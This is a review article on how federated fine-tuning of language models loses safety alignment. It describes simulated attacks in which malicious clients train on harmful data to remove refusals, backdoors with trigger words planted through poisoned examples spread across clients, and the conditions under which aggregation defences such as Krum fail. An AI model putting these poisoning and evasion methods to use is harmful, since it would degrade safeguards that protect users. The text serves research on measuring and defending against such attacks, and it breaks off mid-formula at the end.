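# Loss of Safety Alignment in Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models

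## How federated fine-tuning works and how its safety is measured

Federated fine-tuning adapts a large language model using training data that stays with several separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which averages these changes into one shared model. In simulations since 2024, the shared model has repeatedly ended up answering harmful requests it should refuse. This happened both when a participant deliberately trained on harmful material and when no participant intended harm. Almost all of the measurements come from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, in federations simulated on a research group's own computers.

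Developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues text fluently but has not been specifically trained to follow or refuse instructions. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on a chosen set of examples. It is usually called instruction tuning when each example pairs an instruction with a good response. Safety alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Developers do this with example refusals and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model towards responses that people rated highly. Models with "Chat" or "Instruct" in their names have usually gone through all of these stages.

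Later fine-tuning can undo the alignment. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier evidence. Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat and Mixtral-Instruct models on an adversarial dataset, and the models went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1% of them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on general-purpose instruction sets with no harmful content, and both models gave more harmful responses on average than before. In those experiments one party held all the data and could read it, which nobody can do in a federation.

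Federated learning is deliberately designed so that the server does not see the training data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it for use on phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). What people type on their phones is useful for training a keyboard to predict words, but it includes passwords and private messages. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Avent, Kairouz and colleagues widened the definition to cover organisations that want to train a model on their combined data but cannot share it directly. Confidentiality or the law may prevent sharing, and sometimes a single company cannot combine data from its own regional branches.

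A federation of phones can have millions of participants, called clients, each of which will probably take part in a given training task only once. A federation of institutions, such as hospitals or banks, usually has no more than a hundred clients, according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022), and each can take part in every round. Two early safety simulations were on the scale of a group of hospitals. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) mostly used ten clients, and *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) mostly used fifteen.

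### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same four steps.

1. The server chooses the clients for this round and sends them the current global model.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps.
3. Each client sends back the trained copy, or just the difference between that copy and the model it received. This difference is the client's update.
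4. The server averages what has come in, and the average becomes the next global model.

The standard rule for step 4 is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. With θ for the trainable parameters, the server computes

θ(t+1) = Σₖ pₖ θₖ(t), where pₖ = Nₖ / Σᵢ Nᵢ.

Here θₖ(t) is client k's copy of the model after its local training in round t, and Nₖ is the number of examples client k holds, so pₖ is that client's share of all the examples. A client with 900 examples counts nine times as much as a client with 100. The weight does not depend on what the examples contain, so 500 refusals count as much as 500 harmful answers.

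Li and colleagues write the rule in terms of updates, adding the weighted average of the clients' updates to the old global model. Because the weights sum to one, this gives the same result as averaging the clients' models. They compute the weights over only the clients that took part in the round, as a server must when some clients sit out.

McMahan and colleagues note that averaging the parameters of neural networks can, in general, produce an arbitrarily bad model. They tested this with two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was useless when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this by starting every client in a round from the same global model.

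The number of local steps also affects how closely federated training matches ordinary training on the pooled data. If every client took a single step of gradient descent on all of its data before reporting back, the weighted average would equal one step of ordinary training. Training that way would take many rounds, so to limit communication, clients take many steps per round. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with multiple local steps than with one. Ye and colleagues ran 100 rounds of 10 local steps, and Li and colleagues ran 25 rounds of 50. With more than one step, the equivalence to pooled training no longer holds, and the clients' copies of the model can diverge before the server averages them.

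In this basic scheme, the server receives every client's update but none of the training examples. Some federations also hide the individual updates with secure aggregation, or add noise to them for differential privacy.

### Adapters, sampling and uneven data

Sending all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model back and forth in every round would be slow, and training them all would take a lot of computation on the client. Both safety studies therefore train LoRA adapters, a technique introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The client leaves each large weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, unchanged. It trains two smaller matrices, A of size m × r and B of size n × r, where r is a small number called the rank. The model then uses W + ABᵀ in place of W. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 32, the rank Ye and colleagues chose, the client trains about 262,000 numbers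 instead of 16.8 million.

The clients and server exchange only the adapters, and FedAvg is applied only to them. In Li and colleagues' set-up for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the adapters hold 40 million parameters, or 0.59% of the total, which was enough for an attacker to undermine the model's safety alignment.

In client sampling, the server uses only some of the clients in each round. McMahan and colleagues draw a random fraction of them, because adding clients beyond a certain number helped little. In the main experiments of Ye and colleagues, three of the ten clients are malicious, and the server draws three clients at random each round. On average, about 29% of rounds would have no malicious clients and about 18% would have a malicious majority, so the strength of the attack varies by chance during training. Li and colleagues instead used all fifteen clients in every round, which keeps the malicious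 share constant.

Data are heterogeneous when they differ from client to client in kind or distribution. Researchers call such data non-IID because they break the usual assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed. For example, one person's phone doesn't represent what everybody types, nor does a children's hospital represent all of medicine. McMahan and colleagues note that the error a client minimises on its own data can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of the error over everyone's data. Clients can also hold very different amounts of data, which changes their weight in the average. Ye and colleagues avoided this by giving every client 500 examples.

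Li and colleagues compared an even and an uneven split of data among twelve honest clients. In the even split, each client held a random portion of a single dataset, either MedQA (multiple-choice questions from medical board exams) or MetaMathQA (worked mathematics problems). In the uneven split, six clients held medical questions and six held mathematics problems. Data from real organisations would vary more, since they have different languages, formats and customers, but the uneven split already makes honest updates differ from one another, which makes a malicious update somewhat harder to detect.

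### Scoring the replies

Researchers measure safety by giving the trained model a fixed list of harmful requests and scoring its replies. Ye et al. and Li et al. both take requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and Li et al. also use JailbreakBench. The choice of list can affect the score. In one of Li et al.'s runs, where malicious clients joined a federation training on mathematics, the final model gave harmful answers to 49.5% of the AdvBench requests and 36.1% of the JailbreakBench requests.

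Four measures turn replies into a number. Ye and colleagues report Rule, MD-Judge and RM; Li and colleagues report an attack success rate.

| Measure | How it works | Safer direction | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A program searches each reply for refusal phrases; the score reflects the share of replies that contain one | Higher | Refusals in unusual words; replies that apologise and then comply |
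| MD-Judge | A language model trained as a classifier labels each request and reply together; the score is the share it labels safe | Higher | Its own labelling errors; the difference between a mildly and a gravely harmful reply |
| RM | A reward model, trained to predict how people would rate a reply, gives it a number | Higher (less negative) | Any clear line between safe and unsafe; general quality and safety end up in one number |
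| Attack success rate | A model from OpenAI labels each reply harmful or harmless; the score is the share it labels harmful | Lower | The severity of the harm; the judge's own mistakes, which Li and colleagues acknowledge |

The measures can give the same model very different scores. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on WildChat, a collection of logged conversations with ChatGPT, in a federation without malicious clients. The model scored 79.04 out of 100 by Rule and 43.27 by MD-Judge.

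Two measures can also rank a pair of models in opposite order. In the same study, one model came from a federation that nobody attacked, and another came from an attacked federation, but the server then retrained it on examples of safe behaviour. The unattacked model was safer by string matching (Rule), 82.88 to 77.31, but the retrained model was safer according to the MD-Judge classifier, 84.23 to 66.15. String matching alone would suggest that retraining left some of the damage in place, while the classifier alone would suggest that it more than repaired the damage. The classifier is probably the better guide because it assesses the whole reply, but the study reports no human check of either score for these models.

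A model that refused every request would score very well on all four safety measures but be useless, a point Fraser and colleagues make about safety benchmarks in general. For this reason, Ye and colleagues also score helpfulness on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, and Li and colleagues report accuracy on MedQA and MetaMathQA.

### Two baselines

A study needs a baseline to show that safety has fallen, and the federated studies do not all use the same one.

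Li and colleagues start with four models that developers had already aligned, including LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before federated training, the attack success rate was below 4% for all four, so a rise afterwards means the model has lost some of its safety alignment.

Ye and colleagues start from the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, which has had no chat or safety training. They run the federation once with honest clients only and once with three malicious clients among the ten, then compare the two final models. In one setting, the honest clients train on LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations, and the malicious clients train on unsafe question-and-answer pairs from a dataset called BeaverTails. The attack lowered the Rule score from 82.88 to 49.81 and the MD-Judge score from 66.15 to 25.96. Because the starting model had no alignment to lose, the 40-point gap in MD-Judge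 scores reflects safety that the model would have learned from the honest clients' data without the attack. Even without the attack, MD-Judge labelled about a third of the model's replies unsafe.

A 40-point gap in one design and a 40-point rise in the other are therefore different quantities, and it would be a mistake to rank attacks using both. The chat-model baseline is probably closer to what an organisation would do, since aligned models are freely available. However, even ordinary fine-tuning can erode refusals, so a rise since round 0 does not show that malicious clients caused it. Li and colleagues address this by including runs with no malicious clients. Their results table confusingly labels the aligned starting model "Base Model".

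### How stable the scores are

Safety scores vary even with one measure and one baseline. Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured how much, in experiments where a single party trained each model, without federation. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two general-purpose instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples and no safety questions. They repeated every run five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with some runs on machine-written answers, this produced 150 saved models. They gave each model 440 unsafe instructions from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, ten for each of 44 kinds of risk, and a classifier marked each instruction as fulfilled or refused.

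The share of unsafe instructions that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, though the size of the rise depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, after four passes over the Dolly dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe instructions with one seed and 82% with another.

Repeating the test on the same model also changed the score, because word selection is partly random, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. In one example, a model was asked for an insult aimed at Asian students. One response scolded the user for asking, while another was a xenophobic attack on the students. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher using only one seed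 might have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no discernible difference for Mistral.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, the rise in harmfulness is not a loss of alignment in Li and colleagues' sense, because the models had little alignment to lose. The finding about seeds does not depend on which versions they used.

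A successful attack has an effect far larger than nine points. In one of Li and colleagues' federations, three malicious clients out of fifteen raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 1.3% to 83.5%. But the differences between many defences are much smaller than nine points. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, an aggregation rule called Krum, which tries to leave out suspicious updates, scored 27.88 on MD-Judge, against 25.96 for plain averaging. Their table gives one value per setting and no range across seeds, so this difference could well be noise. Federated results also depend on which clients the server happens to draw, a source of chance that Fraser and colleagues did not have to deal with.

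In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a follow-up from the same institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four aligned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks and tested them with 1,840 safety questions from four sets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics became safer as measured by SORRY-Bench, but less safe as measured by a set of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. For the smallest model, the share of harmful replies often fell during training while the share of requests it complied with rose. Harmfulness generally rose in the first passes through the data and then fell, whereas Fraser and colleagues had seen it stay high or keep rising. So harmless fine-tuning does not always lower measured safety, and whether measured safety rises or falls can depend on the test.

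Some of the replies counted as harmful were meaningless. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on science questions with single-letter answers, began to reply to harmful requests with single letters too. The classifier, Llama Guard, labelled many of these replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting how coherent the replies are alongside any safety score.

MedQA is also a multiple-choice dataset, so the same error, misclassifying terse answers as harmful, could in principle inflate the attack success rates that Li and colleagues report. But in one of their MedQA federations, where the server's defence worked and the malicious clients had no visible effect, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 1.0%. If the judge had been making that error, it would have flagged many more of that model's replies.

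## What the mathematics of averaging predicts

Some effects of federated fine-tuning on refusals follow arithmetically from how the server samples clients and averages their parameters. The calculations below on sampling and accumulation use numbers chosen for illustration and are not published findings.

### Drawing clients at random

In the main experiments of Ye and colleagues, three of the ten clients are malicious and three clients are drawn each round, so there are 120 equally likely draws.

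| Malicious clients in the draw | Number of draws | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 29.2% |
| 1 | 63 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 21 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8% |

Of the 120 draws, 85 (70.8%) contain at least one malicious client, and 22 (18.3%) contain a malicious majority. The chance of having no malicious majority in 100 rounds is less than one in a hundred million.

Under plain averaging, a majority has no special significance. Because the clients hold the same number of examples, each of the three clients in a round supplies a third of the next global model. Over many rounds, malicious clients supply 30% of the weight on average, the same as if all ten clients took part in every round.

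Robust aggregation rules, however, depend on an honest majority. Median, for example, takes the middle value of each parameter across the clients. The median of three values always lies within the range of any two of them, so if two of the three drawn clients are malicious, the result stays within the range of their values, just as it would for two honest clients. If the server drew seven or more of the ten clients, the three malicious ones would always be a minority.

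For larger federations, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients a server should draw to have an honest majority in every round with probability p. ("Byzantine" is the usual word for a participant that may send anything at all.) With T rounds and a malicious share β among all clients, it is enough to draw

ln(4T / (1 − p)) / D + 2 clients, where D = ½ ln(1 / (4β(1 − β))),

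with the fraction rounded up. To be 99% sure over 100 rounds, a server would need 50 clients per round if 20% of all clients are malicious, and 124 if 30% are. These numbers do not depend on the size of the federation, except that a federation with fewer clients would use all of them.

The formula gives a conservative estimate of how many clients the server must draw per round. Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, and training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives a minimum of 57 for the same setup.

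Robust rules did little in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Malicious majorities are unlikely to be the only reason, since about 82% of the draws have an honest majority. Ye and colleagues point instead to the similarity of the updates. Ordinary and harmful examples both teach a model to answer directly and in detail, so the resulting parameters are hard to tell apart.

### How refusals wear away over rounds

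Treat the global model's tendency to refuse harmful requests as a single number s, from 0 (it never refuses) to 1 (it always does). In each round, clients with total weight m train towards 0, clients with total weight c train towards 1, and the others leave s alone. The step size h is the fraction of the distance to its own target that a client covers in one round. Averaging then gives

s(t+1) = s(t) + h[c(1 − s(t)) − m s(t)].

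The two pulls balance at s = c/(c + m), and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by 1 − h(c + m). With m = 0.2, for example, s settles at 80% if c = 0.8 and at 33% if c = 0.1. The step size h changes only how quickly s approaches the balance point.

If no client holds refusal examples, c is 0 and the malicious clients drive s toward 0. Their weight, m, affects only how fast s falls. With h = 0.5 and m = 0.2, s loses a tenth of its value in each round, which leaves 35% after 10 rounds and 12% after 20. Halving m to 0.1 roughly doubles the time needed to reach 12%, to 41 rounds. If the malicious clients leave, s stays at its current value, though only experiments can show whether real models behave this way.

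If c is above 0, refusals would recover after the malicious clients left. At c = 0.1 and h = 0.5, about half of the lost refusals would return in 14 rounds.

The honest clients' data therefore matter as much as the number of attackers. The honest clients in Li and colleagues' federations held medical questions or mathematics problems, so c was probably close to 0. The chat logs in Ye and colleagues' experiments presumably include some refusals, which would put c above 0.

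A small amount of refusal data may exert a strong pull. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a federation in which each client trained Llama-2-7B on 500 instruction examples, 15 of them (3%) about safety. With no attack, the global model scored 95 on MD-Judge when the safety examples were included and 38.5 when they were left out. So c should stand for the strength of the pull, which may be far greater than the refusals' share of the examples.

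Suppose again that three of ten clients are malicious, with c = 0 and h = 0.5, and that the server samples three clients per round and averages them. The model would lose its refusals faster in some runs than in others, but the mean value of s after 20 rounds would be 3.9%, the same as if all ten clients took part in every round.

Sampling clients makes a large difference for a robust rule. A perfect rule of this kind would remove all malicious influence whenever honest clients had the majority, but would follow the malicious clients whenever they had it. With all ten clients in every round, s would never fall. With three drawn at random each round, the mean of s would fall to 15% after 20 rounds, because malicious clients would have the majority in one round in five or six and nothing would restore refusals in between.

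The linear model treats refusal as one quantity, although a language model can stop refusing one kind of request and still refuse another. It also assumes that clients with harmless data have no effect on refusals, but such data can weaken them too. In that case, s would keep falling after the malicious clients left.

There is also no reason to expect refusals to change linearly with the model's parameters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety alignment mostly affects the first few words of a reply and depends on a sparse set of parameters. It also cites work on "elasticity", the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return quickly to its pre-training behaviour. These findings suggest that refusals could collapse faster than the linear model implies, and that restoring them might take more training than removing them.

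Li and colleagues' attack used three malicious clients out of fifteen, so m was also 0.2, and refusals fell by roughly as much as in the illustration. Some value of h would fit almost any single result, so this match is not evidence for the linear model.

### Client drift

Each client takes its first local step from the global model and every later step from a copy already updated on its own data. When data differ across clients, these copies therefore diverge within a round, which researchers call client drift.

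An example with two equally weighted clients and one parameter θ shows the effect. Let the first client's error be (θ − 1)², which is smallest at θ = 1, and the second client's be 4θ², which is smallest at θ = 0. The sum of the two errors is smallest at θ = 0.2, closer to the second client's minimum because its error rises four times as fast. If each client takes one small step per round, the average settles at 0.2. If each takes hundreds, the first client reaches 1 and the second reaches 0 in every round, and the average is 0.5 because each client's result now counts only by its weight, regardless of how fast its error rises.

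Drift would leave this model less safe than training on the pooled data if a higher θ meant weaker refusals, and safer if it meant stronger ones. The arithmetic of drift alone does not determine which is more likely in a real federation.

In the accumulation model, more local steps also increase h. If 10 steps gave h = 0.5, then 50 steps at the same rate would give 0.97, bringing the client almost to its own target within the round. Clients took 10 steps per round in Ye and colleagues' study and 50 in Li and colleagues', so the damage per round is not directly comparable between the two.

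Drift complicates robust aggregation as well. The theoretical guarantees for these rules limit the error to some multiple of the spread among honest updates, so the guarantee becomes weaker as honest clients drift apart. Allouah and colleagues show that part of the error caused by malicious clients never goes away, however many rounds the federation runs. For rules such as trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, that part is proportional to

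q(σ²/K + ζ²),

where q is the share of malicious clients that the rule allows for in a draw, σ² is the random noise in each training step, K is the number of local steps and ζ² measures the differences between honest clients' data.

Taking more local steps therefore reduces the contribution of noise, if each step is correspondingly smaller, but does not reduce the contribution of heterogeneity. In tests on two image datasets with 5 to 35 local steps, more steps gave better accuracy under the stronger attacks. So the common claim that more local training makes a federation more vulnerable is not true in general.

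This guarantee covers only the task the honest clients are training for. If their data contain no refusals, the global model could stop refusing requests altogether and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Averaging the two halves of an adapter

LoRA adds a separate error. In papers on this problem, the product of the two adapter matrices is BA, which swaps the letters in the ABᵀ used earlier. At the start of training, B is all zeros and A is random.

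The change to the model is the product BA, but FedAvg averages B and A separately, and the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products. For example, suppose both matrices are single numbers, and one client returns B = 2 and A = 0 while another returns B = 0 and A = 2. Both products are 0, so neither client's adapter changes the model. But the averages are B = 1 and A = 1, and their product is 1, so the global model contains a change that was in neither client's adapter.

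For two clients of equal weight, the error is exactly

−¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

The error is zero if the clients agree on either matrix, and it quadruples if the differences in both matrices double. Client drift therefore matters, and Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *CFLoRA* that the error can grow with the number of local steps, grows with the heterogeneity of the data, and compounds from round to round.

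The error from averaging the factors B and A separately isn't always large. *FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one client arrives at B = 2 and A = 0.5, and another at B = 1.5 and A = 2/3. Both products equal 1, which is the correct answer. Averaging the factors gives a product of about 1.02.

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the error arises because the same change to the model has many factorisations. For any rotation matrix R, (BR)(RᵀA) equals BA. Two clients can therefore learn the same change but express it as different pairs of matrices, and averaging those pairs can partly cancel that change.

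This algebra does not determine whether the error helps or harms safety. The error could disturb the parameters that refusals depend on, but it could also cancel part of a malicious client's contribution.

The simplest correction is to make sure that the clients agree on one matrix. In FFA-LoRA, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, proposed, all clients share the same random A, which never changes, and train only B. The average is then exact, because

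½(B₁ + B₂)A = ½(B₁A + B₂A).

Clients also send only half as many numbers. Sun and colleagues tested the method with three clients and RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, plain LoRA averaged 82.0% over 20 runs when the clients' data were very uneven, and FFA-LoRA averaged 85.1%. The methods differed more in stability, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points for plain LoRA and 1.1 for FFA-LoRA. With evenly split data, they scored almost the same, which is consistent with the formula.

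Freezing A limits what the adapter can learn. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that if the best solution requires changes the frozen matrix doesn't allow, training stays some distance from it however long it continues. Results under differential privacy conflict. FFA-LoRA did much better than plain LoRA in Sun and colleagues' tests, but *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) reports higher accuracy for plain LoRA on both of its datasets. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues had each client add noise before sending anything, the setting they designed FFA-LoRA for.

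LoRA-FAIR (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets clients train both matrices and repairs the average afterwards. The server calculates the correct average of the products, then searches for a small correction to the averaged B so that the corrected B multiplied by the averaged A comes close to that target. In the illustration with single numbers, a correction of −1 to B would bring the unwanted change back to 0. The method penalises large corrections to keep training stable, so the repair is approximate. To calculate the target, the server needs each client's own pair of matrices, not just the sum of the clients' matrices.

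More recent methods change what the clients do. In FedRot-LoRA, each client rotates its adapter to align with the previous global adapter before sending it. The rotation leaves the product of the client's two matrices unchanged and reduces the error but does not eliminate it. CFLoRA divides the adapter into r components, each made of one column of B and the matching row of A. In each round, all clients train the same part of a given component, either the column or the row, which makes the average exact.

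None of these four papers reports how the averaging error affects refusals. They report accuracy on language-understanding tests, school mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and image recognition. There appears to be no published comparison of refusal rates with and without the error.

Safety studies can still contain the averaging error. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients with some harmful data, drew two of them per round, and averaged A and B separately. Any effect of the averaging error is therefore mixed with the effect of the harmful data. Repeating such a simulation with an exact average and everything else unchanged would separate the two.

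Even an exact average would include every client's change to the model, malicious or not, in proportion to that client's weight.

### Poisoned examples spread across honest clients

So far, the harmful influence has come from clients that deliberately reduce refusals. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, consider federations in which every client is honest but some have unknowingly collected poisoned examples, for instance from public chat logs. They study backdoors rather than the loss of refusals. A backdoor is a hidden association between a trigger, such as the word "Firstly" in a question, and an output the attacker has chosen. They define the success rate as the share of questions containing the trigger that produce this output.

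Zhao and colleagues split an affected client's update into a part from the ordinary task, a part from the poisoned examples, and noise. They assume that the poisoned part points in nearly the same direction for every affected client. Averaging then preserves that part while reducing the noise. If ten updates share a component, their average contains it at full size, while independent noise shrinks to about a third (1/√10). The poisoned part can therefore be too small to stand out in any one client's update but still be clear in the global update.

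To measure this, they define a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. They estimate the backdoor direction in each round by subtracting the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients. The ratio is then

‖P‖² / ‖Δ − P‖²,

where Δ is the global update and P is the component of Δ along that direction. Calculating it requires knowing which clients hold poisoned data, so a server could not use it to detect an attack.

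Zhao and colleagues predict that the ratio rises quickly in early rounds, peaks while the model is learning the association fastest, and then declines. The ratio declines even though the backdoor remains, because once the model has learned it, the poisoned examples produce little error and affected clients' updates look like everyone else's. The researchers also expect the highest peak when about half of the clients are affected, because with fewer clean clients the estimate of the direction becomes unreliable. Their measurements agree with both predictions.

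Their claim that the ratio grows in proportion to the share of affected clients is less convincing. P is squared in the ratio's definition, so if its length grew in proportion to that share, the ratio should grow roughly with the square of the share. The nearly straight line they measured needs another explanation.

The experiments used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two sets of factual questions, and ten clients with similarly distributed data. When 10% of all training examples carried the trigger and were scattered across the clients, the backdoor worked on 93% to nearly 100% of questions containing the trigger. With 2% poisoned, the success rate was already above 70%, and from 6% it levelled off near 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell only slightly as the poisoned share grew.

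Poisoned examples were less effective when they were concentrated in fewer clients. With 10% of examples poisoned, the success rate was below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four were. If the 10% refers to each affected client's own data, as seems likely, then 4% of all examples were poisoned when four clients were affected, and this had less effect than 2% spread evenly.

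The linear accumulation model cannot reproduce this result. If the step size h were small enough for one affected client to achieve less than 1% in 100 rounds, four clients would achieve only about 4%. The linear model probably fails because a language model's output changes abruptly once the planted answer becomes more probable than the correct one. Refusals could change in the same way, in which case a federation's attack success rate might barely change for many rounds and then rise suddenly.

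Zhao and colleagues also tested three defences: Krum; FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates; and FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule. When fewer than half of the clients were affected, the success rate stayed close to 0 under Krum and FreqFed but rose under FoundationFL. None of the three worked well once affected clients were in the majority, the same threshold that matters in the sampling calculation. The abstract's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat is too strong for the results below one half.

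The signal argument should also apply to harmful examples spread across honest clients, provided that they push the parameters in a common direction. But harmful examples differ from a backdoor in two ways. Refusal examples directly oppose them, whereas clean clients have few or no examples that contradict a rare trigger. And if Ye and colleagues are right that ordinary helpful answers push the model the same way as harmful ones, even clients with no harmful examples would add to the signal.

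## Simulations with malicious clients

A malicious client can attack a federation just by training on harmful data. In simulations by Ye and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, malicious clients follow the same training procedure as honest ones but train on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. An attacker could also alter the update before sending it, but neither study tested this, so their results do not represent the worst case.

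### Attacks on a model learning from chat logs

In Ye and colleagues' main experiments, the honest clients trained on conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The three malicious clients trained on either unsafe examples from BeaverTails or a machine-written set called MaliciousGen. Over the 100 rounds, each client went through its 500 examples about ten times on average.

| Honest clients' data | Malicious clients' data | Rule | MD-Judge | RM | MT-Bench |
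|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | No malicious clients | 82.88 | 66.15 | −1.72 | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81 | 25.96 | −2.97 | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 43.27 | 11.35 | −3.62 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | No malicious clients | 79.04 | 43.27 | −1.63 | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65 | 12.31 | −2.73 | 4.54 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 30.58 | 5.78 | −3.03 | 4.40 |

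All three safety scores fell in all four attacked federations. With LMSYS-Chat, the MT-Bench helpfulness score barely changed, so a server that checked only helpfulness would not have detected the attack. With WildChat, the score fell by 0.21 and 0.35 points on a scale of 1 to 10.

MaliciousGen did more damage than BeaverTails by every safety measure. One possible but untested explanation is that machine-written answers are more uniform, so the malicious updates point in more similar directions and averaging preserves more of what they share.

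According to the abstract, the attack can "reduce safety rate by 70%". The largest fall in the tables is 54.80 points, so the figure makes sense only as a relative fall. The closest match is the federation with WildChat and BeaverTails, where the MD-Judge score fell by 72%. For LMSYS-Chat with MaliciousGen, the text reports falls of 37.50 points for Rule and 52.50 for MD-Judge, but the scores in the table give 39.61 and 54.80. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion, but the tables are the better source.

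Ye and colleagues do not report how Llama-2-7B scored before federated training, so the attack may also have left the model less safe than it was at the start.

The attack was repeated with 50 and 100 clients, again with 30% of them malicious. The MD-Judge score fell from 55.96 to 11.35 with 50 clients and from 54.62 to 9.42 with 100. The MT-Bench score fell by about 0.3 points in both cases, more than in the LMSYS-Chat federations with ten clients. The description of these runs doesn't give the datasets or the number of clients the server drew per round. A larger federation evidently gives no protection if the malicious share stays the same, as expected when the server averages the clients' updates.

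The attack also worked on Mistral-7B. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, its Rule score fell from 89.81 to 45.77, a larger drop than Llama-2-7B's, while its MT-Bench score fell from 5.26 to 5.15. This comparison does not include MD-Judge scores.

In another test, each honest client held 250 conversations from LMSYS-Chat and 250 programming exercises. Even without an attack, the MD-Judge score was just 42.12, compared with 66.15 when the honest clients had only conversations. That fits the idea that the model learns to refuse from the conversations, since these clients had half as many. Malicious clients lowered the score to 7.50. Success on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell from 17.07% to 14.63%, a difference of four problems.

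### How much a few malicious clients can do

One malicious client in ten caused a large part of the damage when Ye and colleagues varied the malicious share in a federation with WildChat and BeaverTails. The Rule score was 79.04 without an attack and fell to 54.81 with one malicious client, 36.15 with two, 38.65 with three and 34.04 with four. Nearly all of the decrease came from the first two malicious clients, although Ye and colleagues describe the results as a decreasing trend. The score was slightly higher with three than with two, probably by chance.

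Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, ran a fuller version of this test on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They followed the design of Ye and colleagues closely, with the same numbers of clients, examples and rounds. Their LoRA adapters were smaller, with a rank of 8 instead of 32. They replaced honest clients with malicious ones until half of the federation was malicious. These are the MD-Judge scores when the malicious clients held BeaverTails data:

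| Malicious share | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| 20% | 20.77 | 10.58 | 66.92 | 51.92 |
| 30% | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| 40% | 7.31 | 6.54 | 39.81 | 23.46 |
| 50% | 7.69 | 5.00 | 24.42 | 14.04 |

Two malicious clients caused most of Llama's loss of safety, although nearly half of the rounds would have included neither of them. Qwen lost its safety more gradually. MaliciousGen again did more harm than BeaverTails in most settings. For instance, with LMSYS-Chat and 20% malicious clients, Qwen's score fell to 49.81 with MaliciousGen and 66.92 with BeaverTails.

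The linear model of refusals from the previous section predicts a curve of roughly this shape. Suppose that an honest client pulls the model towards refusing with k times the strength of a malicious client's pull the other way. With a malicious share m, the model then settles at

k(1 − m) / (k(1 − m) + m)

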